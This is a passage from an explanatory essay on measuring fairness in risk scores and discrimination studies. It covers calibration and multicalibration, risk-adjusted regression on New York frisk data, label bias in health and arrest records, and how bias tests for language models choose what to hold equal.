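| People with a score of 8 | Share who turn out positive |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
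| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

All four figures can be correct, and none is simply Emily's risk. This is the reference class problem, which Dawid raised about Sam's chance of dying within a year. If race were the right class for everybody, learning a person's age or disability would never be a reason to change the estimate, which Hu finds wildly implausible. A lender that knew the right class for each applicant could look up the rate in that class and would no longer need calibration to interpret the scores.

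Calibration by race still guarantees that once the lender knows an applicant's score, learning only the applicant's race would not change its estimate. In the example with 400 applicants, neither race nor sex alone adds information, but the two together change the estimate by 20 points. Hu reasonably thinks that a guarantee about group averages is little comfort to the person with the score. Calibration is more useful as a test for missing information, because when a score fails it, the designers learn that they have left something out, as COMPAS did by ignoring sex. Hu's argument does not rule out this use.

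### Calibration for many groups at once

Computer scientists have developed a more demanding standard called multicalibration, which Roth and Tolbert (2025) explain in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. Designers choose a large collection of groups, which may overlap and may be defined partly by the score itself. They look for a group whose average score differs from the share of its members who turn out positive, correct the scores in that group, and repeat the search.

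Each correction makes the scores more accurate overall. In the example with 400 applicants, the mean squared error starts at 0.24. Lowering the Black women's scores from 60% to 40% reduces it by 0.01, the squared error (0.2²) times the group's share of applicants (a quarter). Correcting the other three combinations brings it down to 0.20. Because squared error cannot fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop, and every group in the collection then passes to within the chosen tolerance. The number of groups has little effect on how much data the designers need, but they need much more when groups are small or the tolerance is strict.

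The method also helps when two models disagree. Suppose one model scores a large set of people at least 5 points higher than the other does. The share of the set that turns out positive cannot match both models' averages, so designers can use the data to identify at least one model that is wrong and correct it. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 records would be enough to make two fairly accurate models agree to within 5 points for 95% of people. They conclude that we never have to accept two equally well-supported models that often disagree substantially.

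They do not claim to have found any individual's true risk. They discuss a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the 10 former Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. One spectator, Alfred, is both Canadian and a former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we treat him as a spectator, 10% as a former Boy Scout and 33% as a Canadian. Collecting more records would help with spectators in general, but nobody else at the rodeo is a Canadian former Boy Scout.

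Hu objects that multicalibration makes scores more accurate without ensuring that they mean the same thing for everyone, since an imperfect score must still be wrong about some groups. Roth and Tolbert could agree but reply that the remaining errors affect only groups that are small or that nobody thought to check. How reassuring that is depends on who chose the groups to check. Two models that use only neighbourhood may agree perfectly while both ignore the credit files. Auditors also can't draw up a permanent list of groups, because the groups that matter can change. In an example Stewart borrows from the economist Amartya Sen, people who wear size 8 shoes become a group that matters because their size has become nearly impossible to find.

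### Base-rate tracking

Eva's base-rate tracking, which compares only the groups' average scores and base rates, asks for less than calibration. The idea is that an algorithm should treat groups differently only as far as they really differ. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, illustrate it with two groups of three people:

| | Base rate | Everyone's score | Overestimate |
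|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Hispanic | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The scores are too high by the same amount in both groups, so they satisfy base-rate tracking without being calibrated. The result depends on comparing differences. If we instead divide each group's average score by its base rate, we get 1.25 for the Asian group and 1.5 for the Hispanic group, so the scores fail.

Base-rate tracking cannot detect redlining by coarse scores. Calibrated scores always average out to each group's base rate, so they pass this test too. The lender that looks only at neighbourhoods therefore satisfies both calibration and base-rate tracking.

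Errors within a group can also cancel out. Eva describes an algorithm that predicts drivers' accidents from their credit scores alone. There are equal numbers of each kind of driver:

| Driver | Actual risk | Algorithm's score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Both age groups have an average risk of 3.75% and an average score of 7.5%, so base-rate tracking holds. Eva thinks the algorithm is fair to young and old drivers because it favours neither age group overall. Hu disagrees, because an old driver with good credit is safer than a young one but gets the same score, and leniency towards old drivers with bad credit doesn't help the old driver with good credit. Young drivers may have a complaint too, since the algorithm sorts them by something unrelated to their accidents.

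More generally, Hu argues that base-rate tracking either concerns only averages, which matter less to the people being scored, or rests on the assumption, made without argument, that each person's risk is the rate in one chosen group. In a later paper, *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva argues that the criterion is closely related to a well-known standard of fairness to individuals. But that standard requires a measure of how similar two people are, so someone still has to decide which similarities count.

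### Insurance and the choice of information

Insurers face this decision whenever they set a price. A premium is actuarially fair if it equals the expected cost of the customer's claims. Suppose an insurer covers Eva's four kinds of driver, in equal numbers, and each accident costs $10,000. The fair premium depends on what the insurer uses to set it:

| Driver | Using credit only | Using age only | Using both |
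|---|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | $312.50 | $375 | $375 |
| Young, bad credit | $437.50 | $375 | $375 |
| Old, good credit | $312.50 | $375 | $250 |
| Old, bad credit | $437.50 | $375 | $500 |

The three price lists split the cost differently among drivers, but each brings in an average of $375 per driver, which covers the expected claims. Each is also actuarially fair given the information it uses.

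Suppose the insurer sets premiums using only credit, and an evaluator checks for age discrimination by comparing young and old drivers with the same credit. Their premiums will be identical, because the premium depends on nothing else. The insurer would pass this check even if credit had nothing to do with accidents, or if the insurer charged everyone with bad credit ten times too much.

Comparing premiums with claims is a better test, but it also misses the problem if the evaluator groups drivers only by credit. On average, drivers with good credit cost the insurer $312.50 and pay the same amount in premiums. The evaluator has to group them by something the insurer ignored, such as age, to see that young drivers with good credit cost $375 and old ones $250.

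The insurer also cannot settle the matter by using every available fact. Roth and Tolbert imagine a life insurer estimating the chance that a customer called Alice will die within a year. It can look at past customers of similar age, weight and health, but it will find none who are identical to Alice in every way. And a car insurer that knew the future would charge $10,000 to each driver who was going to crash and nothing to anyone else, which would defeat the purpose of insurance.

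Two people can therefore be equally risky only relative to stated information. Two applicants in the East, one with a good credit file and one with a bad one, are equally risky given their address but not given their files. So the lender cannot defend itself just by pointing out that it treats people with equal scores alike. It has to explain why it used the address and not the file. It might say that the files are expensive or unreliable, or that the law forbids it to use them. If it could easily have read them, its customers have good reason to judge it by the risks the files would have shown.

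## How to measure equal risk

An evaluator who wants to judge the lender by the risks in the credit files has to estimate those risks and then compare applicants at the same level of risk. Most studies of discrimination take the simpler approach of comparing people with the same recorded characteristics. They usually do this by regression, which estimates how much decisions still differ between groups when other variables, called controls, are equal. The choice of controls can create a disparity or make one disappear.

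### Too few controls or too many

A regression with too few controls has the same omitted-variable bias as a benchmark test. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give the example of loan officers who look at applicants' payment history. If payment history differs by race but is missing from the data, officers who treat equally reliable applicants alike can appear to discriminate. Jung and colleagues consider such omissions normal, since hardly any dataset contains everything the decision-maker saw.

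Adding controls can cause the opposite error, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias. The evaluator controls for something that does not justify the decision, and this hides a disparity. The lender that refuses everyone in the East of the city and approves everyone in the West is an example. Suppose credit files would also divide the West's applicants of each race into two halves, one with a 10% risk of default and the other with a 30% risk. The corresponding risks in the East are 30% and 90%.

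| Applicants compared | Minority refused | White refused |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% | 20% |
| Those in the East | 100% | 100% |
| Those in the West | 0% | 0% |
| Those at 10% risk | 0% | 0% |
| Those at 30% risk | 80% | 20% |
| Those at 90% risk | 100% | 100% |

Among applicants with a 30% risk, the lender refuses four in five minority applicants and one in five white applicants, purely because of where they live. An evaluator who controls for neighbourhood will miss this gap.

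*Griggs v. Duke Power* involved the same problem. In 1955, the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, and its Black employees were much less likely than its white employees to have one. The Supreme Court found in 1971 that the requirement had little to do with job performance and was therefore illegal, whatever the company's motive. Ayres points out that controlling for diplomas in a regression would probably have reduced the racial gap. That would not have helped the company's case, because the employees were challenging the diploma requirement itself.

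Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues present a simple model of the case in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. For example, suppose that 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have a diploma. Both groups have the same mix of experience, and experience is unrelated to having a diploma. The company promotes only people with diplomas, whose chance of promotion rises with experience and averages 50%.

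| Employees compared | White promoted | Black promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Same experience | 35% | 15% |
| Same experience, with a diploma | 50% | 50% |
| Same experience, without a diploma | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are averages over all levels of experience. A regression that controls for both experience and diplomas correctly shows that race played no part in the company's decisions. But it also shows no disparity, even though the company promotes white employees more than twice as often as equally experienced Black employees.

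Whether to control for a qualification depends on how relevant it is to the job. *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) contrasts the diploma with a technology company's requirement that software engineers have a computer science degree. That requirement also disproportionately excludes Black applicants, but the degree plausibly teaches skills that engineers use.

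Many characteristics are harder to classify. A postcode can stand in for race and also help to predict default, so including it and leaving it out each risk a different error. Ayres suggested including such variables but capping their influence at a justifiable level, which is difficult to determine in practice.

### Risk-adjusted regression

Risk-adjusted regression, a method developed by Jung and colleagues, uses data to adjust for each characteristic only as far as it predicts the outcome that the decision-maker is supposed to care about. They applied it to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by the New York Police Department between 2008 and 2011. After stopping someone, officers could frisk them (pat down their outer clothing) if they believed the person had a weapon. Frisks suit the method because they have a clear purpose, and officers record whether they find a weapon.

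The method has three steps:

1. Estimate risk from all the available information. Jung and colleagues took the frisks from 2008 and 2009 and trained a model to predict which of them would turn up a weapon. The model used everything officers had recorded before the frisk, including the person's race, age and sex, the time and place, the suspected crime, and reasons such as "furtive movements". The researchers then used it to estimate the risk of everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, whether or not officers had frisked them.
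2. Compare decisions at equal estimated risk. A regression predicts whether officers frisked each person from only two things, the person's race and their estimated risk.
3. Test how much the result could change if officers saw something that the records leave out.

The regression in the second step is

log(odds of a frisk) = θ + g(risk).

The odds of a frisk are the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of no frisk. The function g describes how frisks depend on risk, and each race has its own value of θ, set to zero for white pedestrians. The odds ratio, e^θ, compares a group's odds of a frisk with those of white pedestrians at the same estimated risk, and a ratio of 1 means no disparity.

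The first step includes race because, as with diabetes and reoffending, leaving out race or sex can make the risk estimates wrong for whole groups. Lenders' algorithms omit both to comply with fair lending laws, as Coots and colleagues note, but an evaluator can still use race and sex to check the results. In New York, including race made little difference to the conclusion. When Jung and colleagues estimated risk without it, they still found that officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians substantially more often than white pedestrians at similar risk.

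### What the New York data show

Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The odds were therefore 0.79 for white and 1.33 for Black pedestrians, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio changes with what the evaluator holds equal:

| Held equal | Black odds ratio | Hispanic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
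| Every recorded characteristic | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | about 2.0 | about 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | about 2.0 | about 1.6 |

If officers frisk 44% of white pedestrians at a given level of risk, an odds ratio of 2 means that they frisk about 61% of Black pedestrians at that level.

Controlling for everything except hair and eye colour, which are obvious stand-ins for race, removes most of the raw disparity. Jung and colleagues think this is misleading, because some of the remaining controls, such as "furtive movements", are related to race but predict weapons poorly. If officers frisk people for moving furtively, and report such movements more often for one race, a regression that controls for them treats the extra frisks as justified. Leaving out only the obvious stand-ins for race is therefore not enough.

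Adjusting for risk makes the disparity larger than in the raw figures. The model estimated that 2.7% of the white pedestrians officers stopped had a weapon, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians. If officers had based their decisions on risk alone, they would have frisked white pedestrians more often.

These comparisons cover only people whom officers had already stopped. The lower share of weapons among Black and Hispanic pedestrians suggests that officers stopped them on weaker evidence, although that share is an average and so is subject to infra-marginality. An evaluator who looks only at frisks can't measure any disparity in the stops themselves.

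Police might also have good reasons to frisk people at different levels of risk in different places, for instance if frisks deter more crime in some neighbourhoods. Jung and colleagues therefore also adjusted for the police precinct and the type of location, such as public housing. The odds ratio fell for Hispanic people but not for Black people. They warn that adjusting for such factors can bring back included-variable bias, since a precinct is only partly related to any benefit from a frisk.

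### A simulation with a known disparity

Nobody knows the true disparity in the New York stops, so Jung and colleagues tested both kinds of regression on artificial data. They drew 10 million stops from the real records and simulated which led to a frisk. The probability of a frisk depended on the recorded circumstances, plus a little random variation, but not on race. The simulated officers still frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians at the same risk, because they responded to circumstances that had little to do with weapons. The true odds ratios were 1.6 and 1.7.

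The researchers then analysed a sample of 100,000 stops without using the true risks. In the regression with every control, the estimated frisk rates were similar for all three groups. Risk-adjusted regression gave ratios very close to the true ones.

Someone who wants to know whether race itself influenced the officers could defend the first result, because race had no such influence in the simulation. American law calls this influence disparate treatment, and the usual test for it is the regression with every control. The plaintiffs in *Floyd v. City of New York* presented similar evidence when they challenged the city's police stops, and in 2013 a federal court found that the police had acted with racial animus. But the controls can hide even disparate treatment, as they would if a lender adopted redlining to avoid minority borrowers.

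The simulation shows that risk-adjusted regression measures the intended disparity when the records contain nearly everything that affects risk, but it does not show that New York's records were that complete.

### Testing for unrecorded facts

An officer may notice things that the form may not record, such as how a person answers questions. Jung and colleagues represent all such unrecorded information as one hidden factor that each person either has or lacks. Three quantities describe the factor: how much it raises the odds of a frisk, how much it raises the odds that the person has a weapon, and how common it is in each group. The researchers cannot learn these quantities from the data, but for any assumed values they can use the recorded frisks and weapons to estimate everyone's risk and recalculate the disparity. They then search for the largest and smallest disparities.

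The analysis allowed the factor to raise both odds by up to three times and to be present in any share of each group. Throughout this range, officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally risky white pedestrians, even with location held equal.

To check whether a factor of three was large enough, the researchers deleted 20 recorded circumstances from the simulated data, including "fits description" and "changing direction at sight of officer". These circumstances greatly affect whether a stop is legal, yet deleting them barely changed the estimated disparities, and the range easily covered the true values. An unrecorded fact distorts the estimate only if it is fairly common and is related to race, frisks and weapons. The check is reassuring as long as the facts missing from the real forms matter no more than the deleted ones.

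Jung and colleagues use a newer version of the test that does not require describing the hidden factor. They assume only that the true risks differ from the estimates, on average, by no more than a set amount, and look for the most extreme disparity possible under that assumption. The records limit the possibilities further, because among people whom officers frisked, each group's average risk has to match the share who had weapons.

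The researchers tested an average error of 0.7 percentage points, which is large when only 1.7% of people have a weapon. They divided the police precincts into three sets by the share of stops that involved non-white people. In the set with the highest share (97% or more), an error of 0.7 points could reverse the disparity or conceal one about ten times larger than the estimate. The citywide result was more robust. A claim about those precincts in particular would need better evidence.

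### When one number is not enough

An odds ratio averages over all levels of risk, so it can hide a difference between groups that reverses from one level to another. In New York, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black pedestrians, but frisked high-risk Black pedestrians more often than high-risk Hispanic pedestrians. Which of the two groups they treated worse therefore depends on how the evaluator weights the levels. If most Hispanic pedestrians were low-risk and most Black pedestrians were high-risk, most people in each group would have faced a higher frisk rate than equally risky members of the other group. Officers frisked both groups more often than white pedestrians at every level of risk, so the direction of that comparison does not depend on the weights.

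Risk also had only a slight effect on whom officers frisked. They frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk people, and the highest-risk people had only about a 10% chance of having a weapon. Jung and colleagues point out that officers could find as many weapons with far fewer frisks, particularly of minorities, if they concentrated on high-risk people.

In American law, a plaintiff can win a disparate-impact case by showing that a less harmful alternative would work as well, even if the defendant has justified the existing policy. Grossman and colleagues studied about 1.5 million stops by Californian police in 2022. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people with a similar estimated chance of carrying contraband. The researchers then simulated policies of searching everyone above a given risk, some of which found more contraband with fewer searches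 and smaller racial gaps. An evaluator who only compared people at equal risk would not learn how much of the gap the police could have avoided. Courts have not settled whether a police force or an employer must adopt a statistical model because it would do better.

### Choosing a list of legitimate characteristics

Instead of estimating risk, an evaluator can list the characteristics that may justify different decisions and compare people who match on them. Researchers call the gap that remains conditional demographic disparity. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, illustrate it with a lender that approves half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants:

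| Income | Share of men | Men approved | Share of women | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Low | 60% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

At every income level, the lender approves men 20 percentage points more often than women. Overall approval rates are equal only because the women who apply have higher incomes. If applicants with the same income are equally qualified, the lender appears to discriminate against women.

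When the gap varies between levels, the evaluator also has to decide how to combine the results. Ghassemi and colleagues consider weighting the levels equally or by the number of people in each. Our redlining lender, for example, has a gap of 60 points at 30% risk and no gap at the other two levels. The average gap is 20 points if the three levels are weighted equally and 30 points if they are weighted by the number of applicants. If the list contains only neighbourhood, the average is zero.

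Ghassemi and colleagues leave the choice of characteristics "up to the user", who might be a regulator, a court, an outside auditor or the lender itself. Duke Power would presumably have put the diploma on its list. An independent auditor might choose better, but would still have to defend each item. Long lists are also harder to use, because the auditor needs several people from each group with every combination of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 combinations, many of which may contain hardly anyone.

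A list still has some advantages over an estimate of risk. It requires no record of outcomes, and the public can read it and object to it. A legislature can also leave out a characteristic that predicts well, for example because it thinks accurately measured risk partly reflects past injustice. Risk-adjusted regression counts anything that predicts the outcome, which is a strength if prediction is the only legitimate aim and a weakness otherwise.

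Estimating risk also requires judgment. Somebody has to decide that the purpose of a frisk is to find weapons, and whether location may count separately. But after that, a company that wants to justify a requirement has to show that the requirement predicts something relevant. With a list, the company may only have to get the requirement included.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Estimating risk also requires records of outcomes, but police have none for the people they did not frisk, and lenders have none for the people they refused. Jung and colleagues therefore had to assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those officers frisked were no riskier than the rest. If officers frisked white pedestrians only when they saw an unrecorded sign of a weapon, the model would overestimate the risk of other white pedestrians and exaggerate the disparity.

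The same problem can make unequal treatment look equal. Suppose that 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B have identical credit files. In each group, half have a 10% risk of default and half a 50% risk, and only an interview can tell them apart. In the past, loan officers interviewed group B's applicants and approved the safer half. They approved half of group A's applicants at random, without interviewing any of them.

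| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True average risk | 30% | 30% |
| Default rate among approved applicants | 30% | 10% |
| Score from a model trained on the records | 30% | 10% |
| Decision with a 20% threshold | Refuse | Approve |

If the lender replaces the interviews with the model, it will refuse everyone in group A and approve everyone in group B, although the groups are identical. An evaluator who estimates risk from the same records will conclude that the lender applied one threshold to everybody. Nobody will discover the mistake until about 30 of the 100 borrowers in group B default.

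The tests for unrecorded facts can indicate how serious such a mistake might be. A lender can also gather better evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though some of them will default. Police could hardly justify frisking people at random for the same purpose.

### Outcomes that the decision changed

In other settings, records exist for everyone, but the decision has altered the outcome. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) studies hotlines for reporting child abuse and neglect. American agencies receive more than four million such calls a year, and call workers must decide which families to investigate. To help them, some agencies use or are developing models trained to predict outcomes such as whether someone reports the family again within six months. But an investigation can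 prevent another report.

In the following invented example, two groups of families have the same risk, but call workers used to investigate group B far more often:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without an investigation | 40% | 40% |
| Risk after an investigation | 10% | 10% |
| Share investigated in the past | 20% | 80% |
| Share with another report | 34% | 16% |

A model trained on the last row would give families in group A twice the score of families in group B. If the agency investigated every family scoring above 25%, it would investigate all of group A and none of group B. It would treat families with equal scores alike, but it would leave group B's children without help because earlier investigations had worked.

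Coston and colleagues recommend estimating what the risk would be under one particular decision, usually the decision not to intervene. In the example, the agency would train its model only on families that call workers did not investigate, and both groups would score 40%. This requires two main assumptions. The first is that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which nobody can test. The second is that every kind of family had some chance of not being investigated; otherwise the model would have no cases of that kind to learn from.

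Evaluators must make the same correction when they check the scores. A score of 40% would look much too high for group B if they compared it with the 16% in the records. To avoid this, Coston and colleagues use a method that combines a model of outcomes with a model of past decisions and remains reliable if either one is correct. They also found that adjusting a model to meet a fairness criterion on recorded outcomes can increase the disparity between groups when it is measured against what would have happened without intervention.

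### Outcomes that the records misstate

The recorded outcome may also be the wrong thing to predict. Label bias arises when it misstates the real outcome by different amounts in different groups. ("Label" is the machine-learning term for the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.)

Arrests, which risk scores for defendants usually treat as a record of crime, are a common example. Suppose that police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily and arrest 60% of the people there who commit a crime, compared with 40% in group B's neighbourhoods. Ignoring arrests of innocent people, two sets of defendants could look like this:

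| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Commit another crime | 40% | 60% |
| Offenders whom the police arrest | 60% | 40% |
| Arrested again | 24% | 24% |

A score that accurately predicts arrests would be 24% for both groups. The court would treat them alike, and an evaluator using the same records would find that the score was calibrated and that the court had treated equal risks equally. But the court would hold group A to a stricter standard, since its members are much less likely to commit another crime. More records of the same kind would only make the 24% estimate more precise.

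Both sides in the COMPAS dispute relied on new arrests, so changing the comparison doesn't avoid the problem. Evaluators can reduce it by using crimes that police usually learn about from victims rather than patrols. They can also ask how unequal the chances of arrest would have to be to change their conclusion. Neither method reveals the true rates, because victims may not report a crime and police may not solve it.

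A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues found the problem in a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to select patients for extra help with complex health problems. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were considerably sicker. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how much help they needed.

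A hospital that enrolled everyone above a certain score would have treated equally expensive patients alike, but not equally sick ones. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the company that made the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. They could do this because the hospital had other data on patients' health, such as their chronic illnesses.

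Designers often train models on earlier human judgments because there is no better record. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, say this is typical in hiring, university admissions and content moderation. If managers have undervalued women, a model that predicts managers' ratings will give a woman a lower score than an equally good man. An employer who hires everyone above the same score will then repeat the managers' bias while seeming to treat equally qualified people alike. Isley and colleagues propose to reduce this bias by representing candidates with interpretable features based on a rubric, a list of criteria for judging them.

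Evaluators may be able to establish the right answer in a few cases, for example by having experts review them closely. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) proposes a machine-learning method for measuring bias in human decisions when such answers are scarce. The method still requires knowing the correct decision in at least some cases.

The tests for unrecorded facts do not detect label bias, because they assume the recorded outcome is correct. That assumption is fairly safe in New York, since an officer either finds a weapon or does not. But an evaluator of the health algorithm who used cost as the outcome could run the same tests, find that no plausible hidden factor changed the result, and still not notice that the Black patients were sicker.

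## What evaluations of language models hold equal

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write replies to messages called prompts. Most prompts do not ask the model to decide who gets a loan or a job, so evaluators often have no approval rates to compare and no later outcome to check. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, points out that people are more likely to ask a chatbot for help with their own CV than to ask it to rank other people's. The study uses "first-person fairness" to mean fairness to the person using the chatbot.

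Evaluators still have to choose what to hold equal when they compare groups:

| Design | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity swap | The whole prompt | The user's stated or implied group |
| Test of natural phrasing | The task | The user's group and wording |
| Comparison of overall rates | Nothing about the people | Everything that distinguishes the groups |
| Test of difference awareness | The format of the question | Whether group should change the answer |

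### Changing only the user's identity

ChatGPT can store a user's name for later chats, and at the time of OpenAI's study it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. Eloundou and colleagues collected 1.1 million real prompts and had six OpenAI models answer them as if the users had different names. The names suggested men or women from four racial groups. The researchers used only the first message of each chat, because a different reply might have led the user to write something else next.

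A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time, so one pair of replies is weak evidence of bias. Suppose a user asks for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the chatbot picks each meaning half the time regardless of the user's name. If each random pair has one reply to a woman's name and one to a man's, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering in 25% of pairs, which looks like a stereotype. The reverse happens in another 25%. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of stereotyped ones, which correctly gives zero here.

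On random English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Requests to write a story produced the most, with a rate above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other models stayed below 1% on all 66 types of task. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or race in the accuracy, clarity or other qualities of replies. A rate of 0.1% would still mean up to 1,000 stereotyped pairs of replies per million, which no single user could notice.

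There were too many pairs for people to rate, so the researchers used GPT-4o. When they included in the prompt which group had received each reply, GPT-4o labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they switched the groups. They therefore hid the groups and had GPT-4o pick which reply a stereotype would match with each group. On a smaller sample, its ratings correlated closely with people's ratings for gender stereotypes (0.86), but less closely for stereotypes about Asian (0.75), Black (0.67) and Hispanic users (0.34). The low rates are therefore better evidence about gender than about race.

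Only the name changes, so a net difference too large to be chance must come from the name. That difference may or may not be harmful. For example, the models sometimes recommended an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name, which some users might find helpful and others insulting.

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 requests for career advice and began each with a sentence stating the user's identity, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". The eight identities combined two ages, two genders and two origins (US-born or immigrant). They sent every version to an old release of GPT-4 and to Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B, and asked for replies of 120 to 150 words in a fixed format.

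Neither model refused any request, but the tone of the replies varied. The researchers counted hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" and used a standard program to score how positive each reply sounded. These were the largest gaps on each model's most uneven measure:

| Measure | Lower | Higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, hedging | Older US-born women: 0.40 | Younger US-born men: 0.73 | 0.012 |
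| GPT-4, hedging | Older US-born women: 0.40 | Younger immigrant men: 0.77 | 0.033 |
| LLaMA, positive tone | Older immigrant women: 0.55 | Younger immigrant men: 0.75 | 0.047 |
| LLaMA, positive tone | Older immigrant women: 0.55 | Younger US-born men: 0.79 | 0.070 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if identity made no difference. For GPT-4, the gap is about one extra hedging word in every two or three replies. Eight identities make 28 pairs, so we would expect one or two pairs to have a p-value below 0.05 on each measure by luck. A standard correction for 28 comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.002, and none of these results is near that. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues call their findings exploratory, which seems right. It is also unclear who is worse off, since cautious career advice may be more honest than confident advice.

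The equal refusal rates are weak evidence too. A model has little reason to refuse anyone career advice, and a group with zero refusals out of 30 could still have a true refusal rate of nearly 10%. A low overall refusal rate is also compatible with a high rate for one group. If a model refused 1% of harmless requests that touched on sensitive topics, and all the refusals went to a group that sent a tenth of those requests, that group would face a refusal rate of 10%. Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused such requests therefore doesn't show that it refused different groups at equal rates.

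### The bias tests in system cards

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's bias and integrity tests in a 2026 system card cover political even-handedness and elections, and include a set of questions called BBQ.

The even-handedness test resembles an identity swap. As AINews describes it, Anthropic sends a model two versions of a request from opposing political viewpoints and checks whether it engages with both equally, acknowledges opposing perspectives and refuses either. Fortune (2025) gave these scores from November 2025 for models that have since been replaced by newer ones:

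| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Changing the political viewpoint in a request also changes the task. An essay for a tax cut and an essay against it need different arguments, so one may be better because the evidence for that side is easier to find. A gap in quality shows that the model answered one request better than the other, but not that it would treat a conservative and a liberal differently if both asked for the same recipe.

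The scores also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded 250 prompts that Claude had also graded. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed even though one of them was polite and neutral but had not done what the user asked.

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, changes the people in a short story instead of the user. In one story, two people enter a lawyer's office, one carrying a new briefcase and the other using a wheelchair, and the model has to say who could not understand the discussion. The correct answer is that the story does not give enough information to tell, though other versions of it do.

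Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave six models BBQ questions that combined race with either gender or socioeconomic status. When the story left the answer open, the models mostly answered that it could not be determined, so there were few wrong answers to check for bias. When the story settled the answer, the models were more accurate on race and socioeconomic status if the correct answer fitted a stereotype, but five of the six were more accurate on race and gender if it went against one.

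A gap on BBQ is evidence that stereotypes affect how a model interprets text about people. But a good score does not show that the model serves different users equally well, because the test does not vary who the user is.

### Why an identity swap misses dialect and style

An identity swap compares replies to the same words, but people from different groups may not use the same words. Suppose a chatbot ignores names completely. It answers 90% of questions correctly when they are in standard English and 70% when they are in a particular dialect, which group B uses more than group A:

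| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written in the dialect | 10% | 60% |
| Correct answers, standard English | 90% | 90% |
| Correct answers, dialect | 70% | 70% |
| Correct answers overall | 88% | 78% |

Group B gets wrong answers nearly twice as often as group A (22% against 12%), but the evaluator finds no gap because swapping the name on any of these questions doesn't change the model's answer. Holding the wording equal hides the difference, just as holding neighbourhood equal hid the effect of redlining.

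Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect bias that comes through writing style or choice of topic. They cite a 2024 study by Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara, which found that GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with limited English or less education. But those researchers put a description of the user before a multiple-choice question, so their study was also an identity swap. The result shows that GPT-4 reacted to the description. The gap may be larger or smaller when people with limited English write in their own words.

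### Letting the wording vary

Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, held the task equal and changed the phrasing. The task was to predict a person's income range from a standard dataset on American adults. The researchers had one language model, LLaMA-2-13B, rewrite each question as if a white or Black man or woman had asked it. A small model called OpenThinker2-7B then answered. They measured its accuracy and how much its answers varied within each group's phrasings:

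| Phrasing attributed to | Accuracy | Variability |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 70% | 0.04 |
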